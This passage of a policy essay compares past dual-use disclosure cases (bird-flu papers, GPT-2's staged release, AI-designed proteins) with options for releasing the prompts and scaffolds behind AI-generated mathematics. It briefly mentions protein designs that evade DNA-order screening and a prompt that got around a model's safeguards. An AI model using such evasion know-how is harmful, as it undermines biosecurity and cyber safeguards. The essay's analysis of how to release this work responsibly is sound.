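The US government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April, four months after announcing the original recommendation, and the journals published the papers in May and June. The Dutch government was separately reviewing Fouchier's work, so an American committee could not settle the matter alone.

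The board reversed its advice partly because it came to think the viruses were less dangerous than it had feared, so the reversal doesn't prove that removing details never works. But without a system for sharing the details selectively, the board had to choose between giving them to everyone and withholding them from people who could use them to prevent a pandemic. Both sides of the board urged the government to build such a system.

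### How US policy defines dangerous biology

The US government introduced a policy on "dual use research of concern" in the same week as the board's second meeting. It covers research reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied" to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes much research, since almost any knowledge of biology might eventually contribute to a weapon.

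A definition like that is hard to apply to thousands of grants, so the 2012 policy first narrowed the field with two lists. A project needed review only if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, among them anthrax, Ebola, smallpox, plague and highly pathogenic bird flu. It also had to have, or be likely to have, at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
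- helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making the agent more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list.

The ferret experiments met both conditions because they used a listed virus and changed how it spread. The policy would not have covered the same experiments on an equally dangerous virus that wasn't listed. If a project met both conditions, officials then had to decide whether it also met the broader definition. If it did, they would agree on a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk, which might cover what to publish, when and to whom. If that was not enough, an agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily.

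The government added rules for universities in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. A 2024 policy combined the two but did not take effect as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

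The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It drops the list of 15 agents and covers any biological agent that can cause harm. The seven effects remain almost unchanged, but the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard.

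Federal agencies may no longer fund research that meets the test of serious consequences and is intended to have one of these effects, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. They may fund research with a less certain potential for such effects only after an independent body has reviewed it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The suspension from 2025 continues until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the reviews. The deadlines for creating the review body and advising institutions fell in October and November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees.

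Dropping the list lets the rules cover dangerous agents that nobody thought to include, but it makes them harder to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will leave people unsure which studies the government will support.

The new policy is stricter about funding than about publication. Journals "should consider" review procedures for risky papers, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The policy does not ban purely computational research, even the design of a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. It would cover a plan to make the agent. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments in AI and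 biology, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright ban.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text unusually well for its time. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the largest, with about 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading or abusive text. No law or outside committee required OpenAI to withhold it.

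MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI switched to a staged release of larger and larger versions. In August it released one with 774 million parameters, half the size of the largest. OpenAI planned to release the full model a few months later, but said it might change its mind if its research partners found a problem or people misused that version.

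OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, about nine months after first announcing it. By then, others had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It also said the full model would help people detect text generated by GPT-2.

The last stage of OpenAI's staged release had stopped keeping large language models from people who might misuse them before the stage ended. Unlike secrecy, though, staging let OpenAI watch what people did with a weaker version before releasing a stronger one. But it is hard to learn much from an absence of misuse. If few people abuse a small model, the large one may be safe, or the small one may not have been useful enough to abuse.

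GPT-2 is the only one of the four cases in which people withheld a general-purpose tool because of how others might use it. In that respect it is the closest match to a mathematics recipe, but it is less similar in another, because OpenAI withheld the model's weights rather than instructions for using them.

### AI-designed proteins

Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still needs DNA that encodes it, and usually orders that DNA from a specialist company. These companies screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. But an AI design tool can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays much the same. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines this weakness and how to make screening more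 robust against it.

Their data and methods could help a screening company test its software or help an attacker get past it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers handled this by publishing the paper but putting sensitive material into a tiered access system, which they run with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Other researchers have to apply for the material.

This is close to the system that the NSABB called for in 2012 and that participants at the Geneva meeting thought they could not build quickly. It was easier to build in 2025, partly because the authors planned it while preparing the paper, whereas in 2012 two finished papers were already waiting. The main users of the data were also a fairly small group of companies and screening specialists, rather than health laboratories in dozens of countries with their own laws on access to information. A single paper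 can't show how such a system would handle hundreds of applicants, or whether it would keep the material secret for years.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Material withheld | Who decided | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | None automatically; the NSA could ask for cuts or delay | Authors, after advice from the NSA | Time taken by review | About 46 papers by 1982; concerns about two, both resolved |
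| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Methods and mutations | Authors and journals, after advice from a government board | Four months until the government supported publication | Both papers published by June 2012 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger versions of the model | OpenAI | About nine months | Full model released after others had released larger ones |
| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Sensitive data and code | The researchers, with IBBIS | Open-ended | Researchers can apply for access |

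All four relied on voluntary cooperation. Governments had stronger powers in the first two cases, including secrecy orders and classification, but officials withdrew the secrecy order on Davida's device because of the outcry it caused.

### Would a benign result have triggered a review?

None of the rules in these cases would have required a lab to submit the prompts and scaffolds behind a theorem about fluids for review. The 2012 biology policy covered work on 15 agents, and the Navier–Stokes proof involves none of them. The U.S. Government no longer relies on that list, but its 2026 policy still covers only the life sciences. Even a prompt for designing a new virus would generally fall outside the funding ban until someone proposed to make the virus.

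The NSA's scheme is a closer parallel because it dealt with mathematics. The agency chose which subjects to cover after consulting the relevant societies. Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES would almost certainly have qualified, as would the cryptographic weaknesses that two labs reported to the US government before their December 2026 announcement. A proof about fluids would not have qualified, while a theorem about the zeta function is harder to classify because it concerns prime numbers, and RSA depends on them. Davida expected this sort of boundary to cause trouble. The NSA reviewed manuscripts, so its reviewers would never have seen prompts that a lab left out of its paper.

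Reviews in the other cases began because someone noticed a danger. The NSABB credited the authors, the journals and their peer reviewers with recognising the problem in the flu papers before publication. Wittmann and colleagues knew from the start that they were studying how to evade a safeguard. A referee who reads a harmless proof has no such warning, because any danger would lie in what the same prompts and scaffold could do on another task, which nobody can discover from the proof.

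OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 could apply to prompts and scaffolds, because it concerned how a general tool might be used rather than the subject of a paper. But it leaves the decision to the lab alone, and critics suspected a publicity stunt even though OpenAI explained its reasons. Outsiders would have even more reason to doubt a lab that withheld prompts and scaffolds, because of its commercial motives.

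### Which lessons apply to recipes?

The flu board wanted to publish a result and withhold the method, and AI labs already do this with their theorems. Withholding the method harms science less in mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof without the prompts, although they lose the other benefits of disclosure. Without the methods and mutations, other virologists could not have checked the ferret experiments or looked for the same changes in wild viruses.

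Recipes are also much easier to copy than viruses. Someone who reads the methods of a flu paper still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to use them, and may fail, while someone who reads a prompt can paste it into a model in seconds. Publishing a prompt by mistake is therefore harder to correct, and managed access is more fragile because a single approved user could leak a page of text. The Geneva group's worry about confidentiality applies more strongly to a prompt than to a large collection of data. It applies less to a scaffold that few people could afford to run.

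The group's doubt about removing familiar methods applies more to short prompts, which outsiders could probably reconstruct, than to the details of a very large run.

A recipe contains no pathogen, so a list of pathogens like the one in the 2012 policy would be useless. The policy's list of effects offers a better model. For example, reviewers could use a security benchmark to test whether a recipe makes a model noticeably better at writing exploits, whatever subject the recipe came from. They would also need a threshold for withholding a recipe. NSABB (2012) supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a "significant and immediate risk". By that standard, current evidence would not justify withholding most mathematics recipes, since nobody has shown that one directly enables an attack. A vaguer standard, such as whether a recipe might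 contribute to harm, could cover almost any advice on using a model well.

Once *Nature* had printed the mutations, Kawaoka could not stop a reader from using them. A lab that publishes a prompt for its own model still controls access to that model, which is a safeguard none of the biologists had. The safeguard fails if the prompt works equally well on a model whose weights are public, so a lab relying on it would need to test the prompt on such models before publishing. The result might change when the next open-weight model is released.

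Prompts differ from the earlier cases most in how long the information stays useful. In 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA was working on codes and equipment meant to last through 2030, and some encoding machines from soon after the Second World War were still in use. Knowledge about such a system could stay dangerous for decades. A mathematics prompt may be obsolete within months because a newer model no longer needs it. A four-month delay, like the one over the flu papers, could then cover much of the period in which the prompt would help either an attacker or a mathematician.

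Any review has to start early because time is short. In 2012, the NSABB said that people should identify dual-use problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. A lab could review a scaffold while its agents are still working on a theorem, because it usually knows what the scaffold does long before it knows whether the theorem is true. The reviewers would need to understand both agents and computer security, as the NSA's reviewers understood ciphers. Some of them should come from outside the lab. The appeal committee of 1981 is a useful precedent, because the NSA's director chose only two of its five members.

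GPT-2 shows the risk of fixing a schedule and then ignoring what happens elsewhere. OpenAI named developments that might make it delay the full model, but it did not bring the date forward when others released larger models. It wanted to complete a test case, which was reasonable for a first attempt. For a recipe that may be useful for only a few months, a lab would do better to decide in advance which events would end the secrecy, such as a rival publishing an equivalent or a public model solving the same problem from a plain request.

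## How could release be staged?

A lab has several options between publishing a recipe on the day of the announcement and keeping it secret for good. It can delay publication, release the recipe in parts, show it only to approved people, have an outsider confirm the lab's account, or test the recipe for danger first. Labs have already used some of these options for mathematics or for cybersecurity models. The others come from software security and auditing.

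### Publishing everything at once

A lab could put its prompts, scaffold code, settings and records in a public repository alongside the proof. Huang and Yang did roughly this with their Olympiad scaffold, and Anthropic came close in August 2026 when it released detailed transcripts of its zeta-function run. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* calls for significant results to be released "as soon as possible", with the prompts.

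Releasing a short prompt takes almost no work, but before releasing the records of a large run, staff would have to search them for passwords, private data and other people's unpublished ideas.

The main risk is that a lab can't take back prompts and scaffolds once it has published them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers, makes the same point about weights. A lab might correctly judge a scaffold harmless with today's public models, then find that an open-weight model released six months later can do far more with it.

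### Waiting

Fixed delays are standard in software security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers normally disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. The delay gives maintainers time to write a patch and users time to install it. A delay is less useful for prompts and scaffolds because there is no patch to wait for.

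The length of the delay is also hard to choose. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, a 90-day delay would have ended before most of them caught up, while a 12-month delay would have covered the whole period but might have lasted until newer models no longer needed the recipe.

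A lab could instead publish its method when the model goes on sale, so that outsiders can rerun it as soon as they read it. Attackers could also use it from that day, so protection would depend on restrictions on the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Astra's broad release at the start of September, a month after publishing the model's ten mathematical results. OpenAI said Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and initially limited its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Someone who applied a mathematics prompt to hacking would have had to get past those limits.

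Labs may also fail to publish when the delay ends. A lab can make its promise more credible by publishing a cryptographic hash of the recipe with the announcement. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can practically recover the file from the string. When the recipe appears, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the lab hasn't changed it. People could guess a one-line prompt and check their guesses against the hash, so the lab should add a long random string to a prompt that short before computing the hash. The hash would also help settle priority disputes, but it can't force the lab to publish or prove that the file is complete.

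### Releasing by component

A lab can publish the least sensitive parts of a recipe immediately and hold back the rest. One reasonable order is to start with compute figures and attempt counts, which help attackers least, then release prompts, then scaffold code. Full traces would come last or never, because they are the hardest part to check for private material.

OpenAI released its October results partly in this way. It promised to add more Lean proofs to the repository as it obtained them, but it withheld most of the prompts and didn't promise to release them. Release by component is most likely to fail by stopping early, because the lab gets credit for openness at the first stage and has little reason to reach the last.

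In July, Anthropic used a different order for its work on ciphers. It published prompts, costs, a description of the scaffold, and Claude's chain of thought from the session that produced the key idea for the AES attack. A single session is short enough to read and easier to check for private material than the full run. But Anthropic chose which session to publish, so readers can't tell from it what the rest of the run was like.

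The components also overlap. Scaffold code usually contains the instructions for each agent, so releasing the code also reveals many of the prompts. A good description may be nearly as useful as the code, because a reader can ask a coding agent to turn it into a working version. Withholding code after describing it in detail may therefore gain only a little time.

### Managed access

Anthropic and OpenAI already run managed-access programmes for cybersecurity.

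In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

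Glasswing is also a precedent for sharing a scaffold. In May, Anthropic let qualifying customers' security teams request the tools it had used with its partners. The tools included reusable instructions, a program for finding likely targets in a codebase, and a harness that maps the code, starts scanning agents, sorts their findings and writes reports. Anthropic wanted customers to get the best performance from public models without a long set-up. Cisco, one of the partners, took a more open approach and published a specification to help other defenders build an evaluation system like its own.

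OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders. OpenAI describes three levels of access.

| Level | Open to | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with normal safeguards |
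| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on more general models, for work such as authorised break-in tests |

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Even organisations in Daybreak Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

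These programmes show that labs can vet hundreds of organisations, but the same system may not work for prompts and scaffolds. A lab can cut off someone who misuses its model, but it can't take back a prompt or scaffold that an approved user has copied. To avoid this, a lab could let researchers run a scaffold on its computers without downloading the code. They would learn whether it worked on their own problems, but they would learn less about why than if they had the code.

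Vetting mathematicians would also be harder than vetting security teams. A security team can show that it is responsible for the software it wants to test, but a mathematician may want a scaffold just out of curiosity, which is a legitimate reason but easy to fake. A lab would probably rely on university affiliation, which would exclude capable amateurs.

Even in security, the programmes have reached only a small share of the people who may need them. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, argues that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community, particularly for medical devices, industrial controls and other specialised systems. It recommends structured access for academics and specialists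 in those fields. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policymakers create a research access programme with an independent mediator, so that a lab wouldn't be the only one deciding who could study its models.

### Deposit with an independent reviewer

A lab could give the whole recipe to an outside reviewer, who would keep it confidential and publish a short finding. The reviewer might confirm when the work began, how many problems the model attempted and whether anyone gave it mathematical hints. This idea comes mainly from auditing. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls for independent audits of powerful models. Anthropic asked academics to confirm its cipher results, but checking a result doesn't verify how a lab obtained it.

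Anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out. To check the lab's account of how it got a result, a reviewer could repeat the run if it was short. But repeating the Navier–Stokes run would cost millions of dollars, so the reviewer would have to rely on its records, which include 2.7 million messages between agents. Reading a random sample would reveal common problems. If 1% of the messages contained something the lab had failed to disclose, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But a decisive hint might appear in only three messages, and the sample would almost certainly miss them. The reviewer should therefore also read everything that staff typed, a much smaller record, and compare it with server logs to see whether anything is missing.

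The reviewer's finding would help assign credit, check claims of autonomy and detect selective reporting, but it wouldn't teach mathematicians how to use the method. The arrangement could also fail if the lab paid the reviewer or controlled which records the reviewer saw.

### Testing for transfer before publication

A lab could test its prompts and scaffold on security tasks before publication, and release them if they improved the model's performance by less than a set threshold. Labs already apply thresholds to models, as when OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities because the model had crossed one.

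To test transfer, the lab would keep the model and amount of computation the same and compare the recipe with a plain prompt and with free security scaffolds. It should also test the recipe combined with a security scaffold, because the recipe might supply a feature the scaffold lacks.

Chance variation makes small tests unreliable. If the model solves about half of *n* tasks with or without the recipe, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

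1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*).

With 33 tasks, as in the Cybench comparison of scaffolds, the margin of error on the measured gain is 24 percentage points either way. With the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, it is 3.6 points. A cautious lab would publish only if the top of that range was below the threshold. With a threshold of 5 points and all of CyberGym, a measured gain of 1 point would pass, because the true gain is probably no more than 4.6 points. A measured gain of 3 points would fail, because the range would extend to 6.6. At $20 an attempt, running every task with and without the recipe would cost about $60,000.

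A recipe could pass the test and still be dangerous. If the model already solves nearly every task with a plain prompt, the benchmark can show little gain from the recipe. Attackers can also adapt a recipe, so testing it unchanged may underestimate its value to them. A lab could let security specialists spend a few days modifying the recipe before the test. It would also have to repeat the test as better open-weight models appeared.

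Labs have reasons to choose an easy benchmark or a generous threshold, so they should publish both before the test begins. But announcing that a recipe failed the test would draw attackers' attention to it.

### Who should decide?

The lab knows the prompts and scaffold best and may be the only organisation able to run the model. It also benefits from favourable publicity and from keeping useful methods away from rivals. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly, but objects to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. It calls for mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures. A similar rule for mathematics could require labs to disclose the number of attempts but not the prompts.

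A scientific body such as AGMAI is better placed to say what mathematicians need. But it would need security experts to judge the risk of misuse, and labs can ignore its advice. Journals have more power over authors who want to publish in them, and could refuse a theorem submitted without its prompts. But labs can publish without a journal, as OpenAI did when it put its 722 manuscripts in its own online repository.

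Governments can compel a lab to act, and may know about threats that outsiders don't. In July, Anthropic wrote that deciding how to respond to an AI-found weakness with immediate effects would need input from academia, government and industry. By December, the US government was considering a larger role. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA might require security clearances for AI cryptography work and a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work, according to the same report. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

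*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that such limits could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because open research and responsible disclosure make encryption secure. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts also think the controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. The NSA also has conflicting interests, because it protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it may benefit from a weakness that stays secret.

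### Does the law require or forbid disclosure?

The US government has already used export law to cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

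Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government appeared to be worried about a prompt that got around the model's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Suspending the model may be more effective than trying to suppress a prompt many people could think of, but it deprived every customer of access.

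The order restricted access to two models and did not address the publication of methods. It leaves open whether the US government could treat a detailed recipe as controlled technology. AGMAI and the Leiden working group have asked for disclosure, but their requests have no legal force. A law requiring developers to document a model would not necessarily cover the prompts that staff later used to prove a theorem.

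### Three recipes

The options have very different effects on a one-line prompt to an unreleased model, a system for coordinating thousands of agents, and a number-theory recipe close to cryptanalysis.

| Option | One-line prompt | System for thousands of agents | Number theory near cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Little risk, but outsiders can't rerun it yet | Mainly helps those who can afford the computing | Others could try it on ciphers in use |
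| Delay | The prompt may be obsolete by the end | Gains time if the system is hard to reinvent | Gives people time to replace weak systems |
| By component | There is little to divide | Description and counts first, code later | Even the compute figures may be sensitive |
| Managed access | One person can leak it from memory | Approved researchers could run it on the lab's computers | Cryptographers could test it on weakened ciphers |
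| Independent reviewer | Can repeat the run | Has to rely on records | Can easily check an attack that runs |
| Transfer test | Cheap | Expensive and imprecise | Should include systems in use |

Keeping the one-line prompt secret would protect very little, because anyone can think of asking a model to try hard, and outsiders can't use the particular model. The lab could publish the prompt with the announcement and ask a reviewer to repeat the run. Leech and colleagues roughly estimated that OpenAI's average October result cost $100 to $1,000. At that rate, 20 repeats would cost $2,000 to $20,000. If only one succeeded, readers would know that the prompt was unreliable and that the lab had probably needed many attempts or some luck.

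Staging makes the most sense for the large system, because attackers might take a long time to build one as good. But the large system is also the hardest to test. A version with 1% of the computation that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $65,000 per task at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $1.3 million for 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, the margin of error would still be 31 percentage points if half of them were solvable without the system. Testing the smaller version also might not reveal advantages that appear only with thousands of agents.

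A few long exercises might reveal more than hundreds of short tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute has two simulated multi-step attacks, and a lab could measure whether its system completes them faster or more cheaply than free scaffolds. Mythos Preview has already completed both, so the lab might need harder ones. In the meantime, it could publish the description, staff prompts and attempt counts, and let approved researchers run the system on the lab's computers. It could release the code once a rival publishes something equivalent.

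The number-theory recipe needs a different test, because a single success against a cipher that people rely on matters more than an average gain. The lab could start with CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic and three universities built for testing models. It should also run the recipe on the public-key systems that depend on number theory, beginning with versions with shortened keys.

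If the recipe revealed a weakness in a system in use, the lab could warn the system's maintainers and withhold the recipe until they had replaced the system. In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack, and it published in late July, but this was easier because nobody had deployed HAWK. In a more serious case, the lab might also have to withhold its compute figures, as Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their discovery dates in December.

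If a lab ran the recipe and found nothing, that would be only limited reassurance. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of finding a serious weakness. Twenty independent runs would still have a 36% chance of finding nothing, and the lab would need 59 to bring that chance below 5%. Anthropic's two July results cost about $100,000 each. At that price per run, 59 runs would cost $5.9 million.
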